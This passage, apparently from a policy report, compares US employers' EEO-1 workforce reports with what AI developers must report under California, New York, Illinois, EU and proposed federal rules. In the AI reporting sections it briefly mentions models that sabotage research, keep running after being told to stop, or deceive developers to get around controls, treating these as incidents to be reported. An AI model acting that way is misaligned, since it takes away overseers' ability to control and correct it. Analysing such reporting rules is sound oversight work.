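The probability that a flagged employer is fair depends on how common discrimination is, which the test does not measure. Suppose that 5 percent of the 110,000 employers discriminate and that the test catches half of them. The agency would flag 2,750 employers that discriminate and about 2,400 that do not. Each fair employer had only a 2.3 percent chance of being flagged, yet nearly half of the flagged employers are fair. *Pernicious P-Values*, a law review article, describes how courts, often with the help of the parties' own experts,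 mistake the probability of a gap arising at a fair employer for the probability that an employer with such a gap is fair.

### The Blumrosen study

Alfred and Ruth Blumrosen tried to use the EEO-1 reports to estimate how common discrimination was. Both had helped set up the EEOC in 1965 and later taught at Rutgers Law School. When Eleanor Holmes Norton chaired the EEOC, Alfred had also designed a program for her to find systematic discrimination by starting from employers' statistics. In a memoir that Morenoff quotes, Alfred wrote that the agency never followed through because the Reagan and Bush administrations disapproved of statistical proof.

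*Intentional Job Discrimination* (Blumrosen and Blumrosen, 2004) describes the study, which the Blumrosens published in 2002 with money from the Ford Foundation. The EEOC gave them the reports without names or addresses, but with each establishment's industry and metropolitan area. They compared each establishment with the average for its industry and area in each of nine job categories. They classed an establishment as a probable intentional discriminator if it employed so few women or minority workers that chance was an unlikely explanation.

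They concluded that intentional discrimination had affected at least two million workers in 1999, at about a third of the establishments they examined. About 10 percent of establishments accounted for some 90 percent of the discrimination they could see in the data, and 40 of the 200 industries accounted for more than three-quarters of the affected workers. *Study Finds Bias on the Job Is Still Common* (Abelson 2002) reported that the study covered about 200,000 employers and identified about 22,000 as "hard core" discriminators. These employers had been below average for ten years and were far below it in 1999.

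The finding about a third of establishments is the weakest. According to Abelson, an employer counted toward that third if it fell at least two standard deviations below average in even one job category. With ten tests each, about a fifth of fair employers would have met that standard by chance.

The "hard core" group is harder to dismiss as chance. The Blumrosens required a gap of at least 2.5 standard deviations, which they described as "a 1 in 100 chance that it happened by accident". If 200,000 employers were each tested once, chance would put only about 1,200 of them that far below average. Ten tests each would raise the figure to about 12,000, so the group's 22,000 employers are too many to blame on luck, even without considering their decade below average. That ten-year record is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the same people would have been working there each year.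 An employer that was unlucky in its hiring in 1990 could still have looked bad in 1999.

Even for this group, the study did not establish intent. The EduLedger's *labor of love* told readers that a gap of 2.5 standard deviations meant a 95 percent chance of intentional discrimination, a misreading that courts also make. The Blumrosens had a legal reason for using the word "intentional", since a court can presume intent from a large enough gap. But a court does so only after the employer has had a chance to explain the gap, and employers in the study had no such chance because the researchers did not know their names.

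The choice of benchmark could have made the estimate too high or too low. Broad job categories and differences between neighborhoods would have made some fair employers appear to discriminate. But in an industry where most firms discriminated, the average would have been low, so many of those firms would have appeared fair. The study gives good reason to think that some employers were persistently far out of line with their peers, though the figure of two million victims is much less reliable.

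### Why screening needs less than proof

The EEOC's proposal to end the reports cites three appeals court rulings, from 2014, 2016 and 2022, to show that an imbalance may have an innocent explanation. In the 2016 case, the court said that statistics are useful only if they compare the treatment of comparable employees, and in 2022 another court said that statistics alone generally do not prove discrimination. The cases were brought by individual workers, who had to show why an employer had treated them in particular badly. The rulings did not overturn the Supreme Court's standard on gross disparities in *Hazelwood*, though few head counts from a form as crude as the EEO-1 would meet it.

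An agency that uses the counts for screening only needs flagged employers to be more likely than others to have a problem. Bendick, who worked with the Blumrosens on a related study of Georgia, told the EEOC that a detailed investigation of a "hard core" employer would be substantially more likely to find discrimination than an investigation of one chosen at random. In the example with 110,000 employers, an agency would find discrimination one time in 20 if it picked employers at random, and more than half the time if it picked from those flagged. Nearly half of the flagged employers it investigated would still be innocent, which is tolerable if the first step is a letter but much less so if it is a lawsuit.

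Blumrosen and Blumrosen proposed that the agency first send a letter telling an establishment that it was far below its industry's average. The establishment could then change its practices, defend them or do nothing. The agency would decide whom to investigate only after that, and it would close the case if the employer showed that the statistics were wrong. They also wanted investigators to check the figures when a worker filed a complaint, which could help an employer that was at or above average.

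Opponents of the reports object that even a letter can do harm. The EEOC now argues that employers who fear being flagged may hire or promote by race to change their numbers, which is illegal. David Fortney told the August hearing that neither he nor the large employers he spoke for had seen this happen. He added that the Labor Department had looked at EEO-1 data in more than 4,000 audits during the first Trump administration and found no use of quotas.

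## What the filings led to: investigations, settlements and measured effects

Officials and economists have used the EEO-1 reports to choose which employers to investigate, to support cases against them, and to measure whether federal policy changed who got hired. The evidence is strongest for the third use. The best-known cases also required complaints, testimony or much more detailed records.

### Confronting whole industries

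The EEOC received its first reports in 1966, when it had no power to sue. Its research office, under Charles Markham, used them to produce studies of whole industries, and the commissioners used the studies to press executives for change. The economist Phyllis Wallace was the office's chief of technical studies. According to MIT Sloan, where she later became a tenured professor, she also gave the data to leading young economists so that they could look for discrimination.

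Markham proposed starting with the textile mills of North and South Carolina, though he had doubts, according to the EEOC's 1968 history. Textile employment was not growing, new machines might eliminate many of the jobs, and the mills had already been hiring more Black workers since 1960. But textiles were the Carolinas' main manufacturing industry, Black employees worked mostly in unskilled and semiskilled jobs, and white workers were leaving for better pay elsewhere. North Carolina had also produced more complaints than any other state, 869 of the 13,404 the EEOC received in its first 18 months.

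The commission held a two-day meeting in Charlotte in January 1967. It called the meeting a "forum" to avoid alarming mill owners, and it forbade anyone to accuse a particular employer in public. Markham's office summarized the EEO-1 data, and an outside economist presented a paper in which he or she called for more and better jobs for Black workers. Only two of the ten leading companies the commission invited made statements. The industry's trade association announced a boycott but later asked to speak at the last session.

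EEOC staff followed up with visits to 100 plants. By the end of July, ten South Carolina mills that worked with the agency had hired 246 Black workers, 41 percent of all their new hires. The EEOC did not compare these mills with mills it had not helped, so it is unclear how much the forum contributed. Heckman and Payner's *Determining the Impact of Federal Antidiscrimination Policy* (1989) examined a dramatic improvement in the position of Black workers in South Carolina manufacturing that began in the mid-1960s. Federal policy may well have contributed to that improvement, but the 1967 forum came too late to have started it.

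The EEOC relied more heavily on the reports at its January 1968 hearings on white-collar jobs in New York, where it based its case against the city's employers mostly on analyses of EEO-1 data. The data showed 1,827 establishments with no Black white-collar workers and 1,936 with no Puerto Rican or other Spanish-surnamed white-collar workers. The commission invited more than 160 executives, and 25 employers and five minority workers testified.

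Some of the companies said they could not find qualified applicants. Clifford Alexander, the EEOC's chairman, answered by pointing to firms that had found them in the same labor market, which he could do because those firms had filled out the same form. A company could still reply that its jobs required different skills, but it could no longer blame the whole city's labor supply.

After the hearings, commissioners filed charges against some of the employers, and the EEOC referred the charges to New York's state agency. The EEOC also recommended that the Attorney General consider suing. By July 1968, the Justice Department had acted on only 12 of the 62 cases of all kinds that the EEOC had referred to it. The EEOC's history says the publicity "no doubt" convinced companies to change their hiring, but it offers no figures.

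The commission also tried private meetings, with help from agencies that had more power over the companies. In October 1967, Wallace presented an analysis of EEO-1 reports to 24 drug company executives at a meeting the EEOC held with the Food and Drug Administration. Officials then visited 32 drug companies and required them to submit quarterly progress reports. In June 1968, more than 100 utility executives attended a similar meeting with the Federal Power Commission. They heard that Black workers held 3.7 percent of the industry's 556,542 jobs, the lowest share in any major industry, and that almost half the companies had no Black employees. According to the EEOC's analysis, 45 percent of the Black employees were laborers or service workers, compared with 7 percent of all employees.

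In these campaigns the EEOC used the data mainly to choose industries, and it had other ways of choosing individual employers. Charges filed by commissioners usually grew out of field investigations, letters, phone calls, and cases in which workers were too frightened to complain themselves. By November 1967 the EEOC had decided 58 of these charges and found reasonable cause in 51, more than double the rate for ordinary complaints. That record was a good argument for letting the agency start its own investigations, though the EEO-1 reports seem to have contributed little to it.

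A 1968 grant program came closer to the screening that Nathan had in mind. According to a later chapter of the EEOC's history, the commission gave $700,000 to 41 state and local agencies, each of which was to use EEO-1 data to pick 25 target employers and 25 alternates. Each agency would first ask its targets to advertise their jobs through Black newspapers, churches and similar channels, and would begin formal proceedings only against those that refused. The plan covered about a thousand employers, but it was too new for the history to report any results.

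### The AT&T case

In 1970, AT&T and its local telephone companies were together the largest private employer in the country, with more than 750,000 workers, over half of them women. The EEOC had received more than 1,500 discrimination charges against the company, about 7 percent of its workload, but still could not sue employers.

The EEOC found another way to act when AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to raise long-distance rates. It opposed the request on the ground that the company discriminated against women and minorities. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1972), the FCC saw no "logical or functional relationship" between telephone rates and hiring. But it agreed to examine the allegations in a separate proceeding run like a trial, in which the EEOC could demand internal records.

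History Cambridge's *Phyllis Wallace* says AT&T supplied enough paper to fill a warehouse. The EEOC built its statistical case largely from this material, which was far more detailed than the yearly EEO-1 form. An EEO-1 report could show how a telephone company's men and women were spread across nine job categories, but it could not rule out explanations the company might offer, such as that women preferred the lower-paid jobs or could not do the others.

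Wallace, who had left the agency by 1969, returned on contract to find experts who could address such explanations. She recruited the economist Orley Ashenfelter and Judith Long Laws, a Cornell researcher whose work disputed that women preferred low-paying jobs. She also found two doctors to testify that women could work during pregnancy.

The government and AT&T began negotiating in October 1972, and federal judge Higginbotham approved a settlement on January 18, 1973. AT&T agreed to provide millions of dollars in back pay and to change how it set pay after promotions, which raised wages for women and minority workers. The head counts may have helped the EEOC see the problem, but the agency won the settlement with AT&T's own records, expert witnesses, and the threat of trouble over telephone rates.

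### Recent cases

At the August 2026 hearing on abolishing the EEO-1, two speakers cited a recent settlement with the trucking company Central Transport as a success for the form. One called the company "Central Trucking", and the other said that EEO data had shown that it disfavored women who applied. The EEO-1 alone could not have shown this, because it does not count applicants.

The EEOC's case against Central Transport began with complaints from two women about the company's Phoenix terminal in 2016, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine. When the EEOC investigated, the company said it had no information on the sex of the people it had hired. But HRD's *EEOC sues trucking firm for allegedly refusing to hire women drivers* points out that it had been filing EEO-1 reports that counted its employees by sex. In its complaint, the EEOC says it compared those reports with job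 applications from 2016 to 2022 and found a statistically significant shortage of women among the drivers hired.

This comparison is imperfect, since a head count includes people hired years earlier. The agency also had accounts from many of the women the company rejected. Several said they had seen staff throw their applications in the trash, and a dispatcher in West Virginia allegedly told one that headquarters had told him not to hire women. The EEOC sued in March 2026. Central Transport denied the allegations but agreed in May to pay $5.5 million, hire an outside consultant, accept a monitor and train its staff on filing EEO-1 reports, according to the EEOC's announcement. The judge signed the settlement on May 14, the same day the EEOC told the White House that it planned to abolish the EEO-1.

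The reports therefore did not start this case, but they were useful once it was under way. The company had filed them with the government every year, before it knew that anyone would use them in an investigation, so it could not easily disown them later.

The head counts seem to have played a larger part in the case against Bass Pro Shops, an outdoor-goods chain that the EEOC sued in 2011, accusing it of refusing to hire Black and Hispanic workers. The company settled for $10.5 million in 2017, so no trial tested how much the head counts proved. Jenny Yang, who chaired the EEOC during part of the case, told Bloomberg Government that the agency's complaint cited EEO-1 reports showing "strikingly low representation" of minorities. She found it hard to imagine the agency filing such a case without them. Yang was in a good position to know, but she was also defending her agency's work.

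In the clearest example of a report starting an investigation, the EEOC subpoenaed a California supermarket chain. A magistrate judge wrote that the "impetus" for the commissioner's charge was the company's EEO-1 report, which showed a nearly all-Hispanic workforce, and that nobody had reported discrimination. Advocates of screening in the 1960s wanted the data to make such investigations possible. The case does not show that the chain discriminated.

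### How much the reports guided enforcement

Chai Feldblum, a former Democratic commissioner, told Bloomberg that the EEOC used the reports to guide investigations but cited them less often in litigation. Yang said that in routine use, an investigator could look up an employer's figures when a worker filed a charge and see whether the complaint might be part of a wider pattern. If it did not appear to be, the investigator could ask the company for less information.

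Annette Tyman, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, which represents employers, thought that losing the reports would not directly affect enforcement because the figures are so general. She said they might support an early allegation but were probably not the "winning evidentiary piece". Her point about their value as evidence is sound, but a report that leads an agency to open an investigation has affected enforcement even if nobody mentions it in court.

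Lawyers in hiring cases need more than head counts once they get to court. In a case against the food distributor Performance Food Group, the EEOC compared the job offer rates of male and female applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2023) reports that the analysis took account of applicants' experience and, for drivers, whether they held the right license. The company still objected that the EEOC's expert had wrongly combined different jobs, sites and years. An analysis based on the head counts in EEO-1 reports would have been much easier to attack.

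Feldblum's account fits the known cases, but neither she nor Yang said how often the reports changed an investigator's choice of target, and secrecy rules keep outsiders from checking.

The best systematic evidence comes from the Labor Department, and it is discouraging. The department's contract office had the same reports and could review any federal contractor it chose. Leonard, in *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation*, found that it had not aimed its reviews at the establishments with the smallest proportions of women or minority workers. The office may have had good reasons to consider other things too, such as whether a plant was hiring. But it evidently did not use its data to find the most extreme employers, which it could have done easily.

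### Measuring the effect of the contractor rules

Economists had more success with the reports. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to avoid discriminating and to take affirmative action. In practice, they had to write plans with goals and timetables for employing more minority workers and women (Leonard 1990). Contractors that failed to comply could lose their contracts, but the government cancelled none on these grounds before 1971, so it was reasonable to wonder whether the order had any effect.

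The EEO-1 form recorded whether an employer had a government contract, so the reports could be used to compare contractors with other employers. In *Measuring the Effect of an Antidiscrimination Program*, Ashenfelter and Heckman (1974) matched the 1966 and 1970 reports of 40,445 establishments to test whether the number of Black men relative to white men had grown faster at contractors than elsewhere, after allowing for region, size and growth in employment. The EEOC paid for the study through the New York nonprofit where Wallace had gone to work.

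They found that it had grown 3.3 percent more at contractors. In a plant where 100 of 1,000 male workers were Black, this would mean about three more jobs for Black men over four years. They also estimated a long-run effect, on the assumption that employers move only gradually toward the workforce they are aiming for:

change in ratio, 1966–1970 = λ × (target ratio − ratio in 1966)

The ratio is Black men to white men, and λ is the share of the gap to its target that an employer closes in four years. The estimates imply that λ is about 0.26 and that a contract raised the target by 12.9 percent, or about 11 more jobs in the same plant. The 12.9 percent figure is a projection from only two years of data, and it would be wrong if employers changed their targets or lost interest.

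The contractors did not offer Black men noticeably better jobs. Relative to white men, Black men moved toward semiskilled factory work and away from service work, but lost a little ground in professional and managerial jobs. Among establishments that had no Black workers in 1966, contractors were more likely to have hired some by 1970.

Ashenfelter and Heckman explained that the study could not measure the program's national effect. If contractors hired Black workers away from other firms, Black employment at contractors would have risen relative to that at other firms without any increase in the total. The effect could also have been larger than the study estimated, because many establishments reported having no contract when another part of their company had one, and so were wrongly counted as non-contractors.

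Jonathan Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984) covered a later period, when enforcement was stricter. He compared 1974 and 1980 reports from 68,690 establishments and found that the number of Black men employed had grown roughly 4 percent more at contractors than at non-contractors. The gains were largest at establishments that had contracts throughout, followed by those that had given up their contracts, and were smaller at those that had recently won one or had never had one.

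That order suggests that a contract's effect can outlast it. Conrad Miller tested this in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), using reports from 1978 to 2004. Employers became contractors in different years, so he could follow each establishment before and after the rules applied to it and compare it with others not yet covered. Five years after an establishment first became a contractor, the Black share of its workforce was 0.8 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or eight more Black workers in a workforce of 1,000. The share kept rising at a similar pace even after the establishment stopped being a contractor.

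Miller argued that the rules led employers to adopt better ways of judging applicants, which they had no reason to abandon later. Another possible explanation is that new Black employees told friends about openings. In either case, comparing current contractors with all other employers would understate the effect, because some of the others would be former contractors that were still changing.

These effects are real but modest and explain only a small part of the progress that Black workers made after 1964. *The Federal Attack on Labor Market Discrimination*, a skeptical review, noted that national trends made federal policy look more effective than comparisons among employers or places did. It also asked why Black women had advanced faster than Black men, and better-off Black workers faster than poorer ones, if federal enforcement was the main cause.

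None of the contractor studies measures the effect of having to report, because the contractors and the comparison firms both filed the EEO-1 and any effect of filing would have canceled out. The studies show that a separate duty, backed by the threat of losing government business, changed hiring somewhat. They are good evidence that routine reports can help a government evaluate its rules for AI developers, but they do not show whether the reports alone would make developers more careful.

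### Relabeled jobs and changing filers

James Smith and Finis Welch objected to this use of the data in *Affirmative Action and Labor Markets* (1984), partly because employers fill out the form themselves and may relabel jobs. A company that wants to report more Black managers can promote someone, or it can move a senior clerk into the managers' row without changing the clerk's job. Ashenfelter and Heckman similarly worried that contractors might exaggerate their progress to avoid an embarrassing investigation.

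This is a serious problem for figures on managers and professionals, but much less so for total employment. Reclassifying a clerk does not add a worker to the form, so relabeling cannot explain why contractors employed more Black men overall. If relabeling explained the gains in skilled jobs, less skilled jobs should have shown matching losses, but Leonard found that Black employment at contractors had risen in both. Some employers may still have inflated job titles. Surveys that ask workers about their own jobs offer a partial check, because the employer does not write the answers.

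The second objection was that different employers file in different years. The national totals can change because firms grow past the reporting threshold, merge or close, even if no employer changes its hiring. Researchers can avoid this by following the same establishments over time, but many are hard to follow.

Ashenfelter and Heckman could match only about 40 percent of the units in their data between the two years, although these had about 65 percent of the employees. To find out why, they contacted some of the larger unmatched employers in Mercer County, New Jersey. An inn had closed, a bank had merged and a taxi company had shrunk below 100 workers. A hospital had missed a year because its new computer system did not work. The telephone company, with 4,617 employees in 1966, had reported for the whole state in one year and county by county in the other. Two manufacturers had used different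 identification numbers. Ashenfelter and Heckman guessed that errors and identification problems caused between 30 and 60 percent of the failed matches.

The matched sample overrepresented large, stable employers, so its results may not apply to small ones. This is a smaller weakness than comparing two different sets of firms and treating the difference as progress. A regulator tracking AI models over time could have the same problem, since developers often rename, split and replace them. It should assign permanent identification numbers to models before the first reports arrive.

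### Progress that stalled

The reports also provide an unusually long record of who holds which jobs. The table below gives percentages from the EEOC's *Indicators over Time*.

| Share of jobs at reporting employers | 1966 | 1983 | 2002 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, all jobs | 31.2 | 43.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Women, managers | 9.3 | 22.9 | 36.4 | 37.2 |
| Women, professionals | 20.5 | 40.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
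| Black workers, managers | 0.9 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The proportion of managers who were women rose by about 0.7 or 0.8 percentage points a year until 2002, then by less than 0.2. The proportion who were Black hardly changed after 2002. Five years is a short period, and the EEOC changed the form in 2007, so the table alone is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. It also cannot show whether men and women, or Black and white workers, were doing the same jobs in the same workplaces.

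Researchers can answer that question with reports from individual establishments. Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, a sociologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has worked with the EEOC's data for about 25 years. He told the EEOC at its August 2026 hearing that segregation by race and sex in both private and public workplaces had fallen after the Civil Rights Act, then stalled at a fairly high level. He said the contractor rules were very effective in the 1960s and 1970s but now produce only small adjustments. Filings from 1973 to 2003 support this, since contractors pulled ahead of other firms fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s.

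The reports show when the slowdown happened much more clearly than why. Enforcement may have weakened, or employers may have made the easiest changes first. Segregation can also persist because men and women train for different occupations.

Researchers have learned more from EEO-1 filings by matching them with surveys of personnel practices. According to Tomaskovic-Devey, they found that some common equal-opportunity programs reduced discrimination, while others did not work and might even be counterproductive. An employer could not easily tell from its own experience whether a program worked, because it would not know how its workforce would have changed without the program.

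Tomaskovic-Devey also said that comparisons of contractors with other firms had shown no evidence that the rules led to discrimination against white men, a major concern of the EEOC's current leadership. He told the commissioners that if they wanted to find companies that did discriminate against white men, he would look in the reports they were proposing to abolish.

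## What AI developers must already report to governments

Tomaskovic-Devey could make that offer because every large employer fills in the same table every year. No AI law in force in December 2026 gives officials comparable data to search. Frontier developers have to describe how they manage risk, tell officials about certain serious events and, in the European Union, keep technical records that officials can request. The US government proposed a quarterly survey in 2024, but the plan ended before the first filing was due.

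### The 2023 order and the quarterly survey

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from companies about industries important to national defense. Any company that was training, or intended to train, a model above the order's compute threshold had to report its training plans, the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave, and how it protected the model's weights, the internal numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model.

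Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they owned, whether or not they were training a model on it. The cutoff was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their top speed, so a month is more realistic.

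In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter. A company would have had to notify the department if it had done a training run above the threshold, owned a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent it questions on the topics in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After filing once, a company would have had to report for the next seven quarters even if it had nothing to declare, so that officials could distinguish companies with no activity from those that had ignored the rule.

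The department expected the survey to cover at most 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 filed. By the EEOC's estimates, the average EEO-1 filer spends about 48 hours.

Like the EEO-1, the proposed survey had a fixed calendar and covered every company above a threshold. The rule listed the survey's topics but left the department to write the questions later, so officials could have sent every company the same questionnaire or a different one each time. They would at least have received comparable figures for computing power. A company that willfully refused to answer would have risked a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers up to a year in prison.

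President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. By the end of that year, his administration was considering a federal standard again, mainly to displace state laws. The post *Here’s the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft that called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The draft described California's new law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. Trump signed a version of the draft in December 2025.

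### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

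A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments.

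The law does not prescribe how to assess risks or what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors already did. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Putting existing practice into law stops a company from quietly abandoning it, but also lets each company keep describing its safety work in its own terms.

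The state receives two kinds of report directly, through its Office of Emergency Services. One covers critical safety incidents, which any frontier developer must report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

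Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule. This is the SB 53 requirement most like the EEO-1, because it makes every company in a class report regularly and confidentially to a government office.

These reports differ from employer workforce reports in their contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments a developer must provide, and that there is no standard procedure for reporting it. One company could send 20 pages on whether its coding agents might sabotage its own research, while another could send two paragraphs reporting that none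 of its models had crossed the company's own danger threshold. Both might comply, but an official comparing the reports could not tell which company used its models more heavily or supervised them less.

Charnock and colleagues drew up the questions they thought developers should answer. Several call for numbers or could easily be put as multiple choice:

- What share of the computing power that the company spends on running models internally goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research?
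- Do those models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the systems that train new models does a human expert review?
- How do the models score on a few public tests of research and programming ability?

No legislature has adopted the list, but it shows that a form on internal deployment can be short. Most of the other questions, such as which uses the company forbids and how it has tested its safeguards, require prose answers.

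Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish, without identifying developers, a yearly report that combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. The EEOC also publishes aggregate data, but its totals come from cells that mean the same thing in every report. California's incident count will depend on what each developer decided was an incident.

### New York and Illinois

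New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor obtained amendments that brought the legislature's original bill close to California's law. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, it also calls for periodic private reports like those California receives.

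Its main addition is that large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services by filing a statement that identifies the company and its principal owners. The state opened registration in the autumn of 2026. This part of the law does produce a standard return, but the return covers only names and addresses. It gives the office a reliable list of the companies that must report to it.

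Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

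In an audit, someone other than the filer checks the filing. However, when an auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, the result depends on what the company promised. A company with a demanding framework can fail an audit that a more careless company with a vague framework would pass.

### European records and European powers

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies and includes more numbers. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk", and heavier duties apply.

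A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will. Since companies budget computing power well in advance, the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means supplying a compute figure. So the Commission should receive at least one comparable number for each of the largest models sold in Europe, but it gets that number once per model rather than every quarter or year.

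The law also requires developers to keep technical documentation for each model, including how much computation training used, how long it took and how much energy it consumed. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, includes a standard form for this documentation. The form has entries for the model's size, the ways the company distributes it, and the compute and energy figures. Companies that fill it out answer the same questions in the same units, much as employers do on the EEO-1.

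But developers usually keep the completed form. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for it, but until it does, it has no returns to compare. To find a developer with unusual figures, an official would first have to request the figures from all of them. With so few developers this would not take long, and the Commission could turn the form into something like a regular return by requesting it from every developer each year.

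For models with systemic risk, companies that sign the code also promise to send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. The reports must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues criticize the code, as they do SB 53, for letting each company decide what to put in this description.

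OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the act, but it has to find its own way to show compliance. The reports European officials receive may therefore be similar for most leading developers but different for the others.

The AI Office has far stronger powers than the EEOC had in 1966. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, for violations that include refusing a request for information or answering it falsely.

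### When a stolen model counts as an incident

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, the developer discovers the theft on March 1, and nobody has been hurt so far. The developer does not have to report the theft under California's rules, which count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European code calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, so a developer that signed it would have to notify the AI Office by March 6. Under the main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, in this case by March 4.

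If these were the year's only events, California would record no incidents, and Brussels and Washington would record one each. Anyone who used the totals to measure safety would conclude that the same company had been safer in California.

California's law and the federal bill differ similarly on loss of control. California requires a report only when the loss of control causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, but it also doesn't define "loss of control". Engineers would disagree about whether the phrase covers an agent that kept running for an hour after someone told it to stop, since some would call that a software bug.

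California and the House bill describe the deception that must be reported in nearly the same words. A developer would have to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The developer itself decides whether the risk has increased that much. An employer filling out the EEO-1 also uses judgment, for example about whether a team leader is a manager, but it must include the team leader on the form either way. An AI developer that decides the deception doesn't show a material increase in risk would not have to report it under this provision.

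The European code covers a broader range of harm and sets deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates and a final report. These matter because a company will seldom understand a complicated failure after two days. California's single deadline of 15 days gives companies more time to investigate, but the state finds out later.

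### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system much like the state ones. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, as his main partner. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

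Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to a new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A large developer would be one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Counting spending is sensible because a new laboratory can train a very capable model before it has much to sell, and California's revenue test would exempt such a company from most of the state's requirements.

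All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, and publish a report with each new model. The information in these model reports would have to be machine-readable, so researchers could gather it automatically, but it consists of items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers would also have to register every year, publish a framework, pay for an independent audit of whether they had followed it, and submit a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. They could agree on a different schedule for the summaries with the Under Secretary, whereas in California the developer can simply announce one.

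The bill would also require the very large developers to undergo continuous assessment by an outside organization licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessors would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report to the government at least twice a year. They would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which goes further than checking whether it had kept its promises.

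A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a quarterly summary filed 30 days late could cost $30 million. Failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An employer that does not file an EEO-1 report risks only a court order to file it.

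The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. The EEO-1 threshold has stayed at 100 employees for 60 years without doing much harm, because an employer with 100 workers is about as large as one was in 1966. A fixed compute threshold would hold up less well, because developers can train a more capable model with the same computing power every year.

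### Anthropic's draft and the fight over state laws

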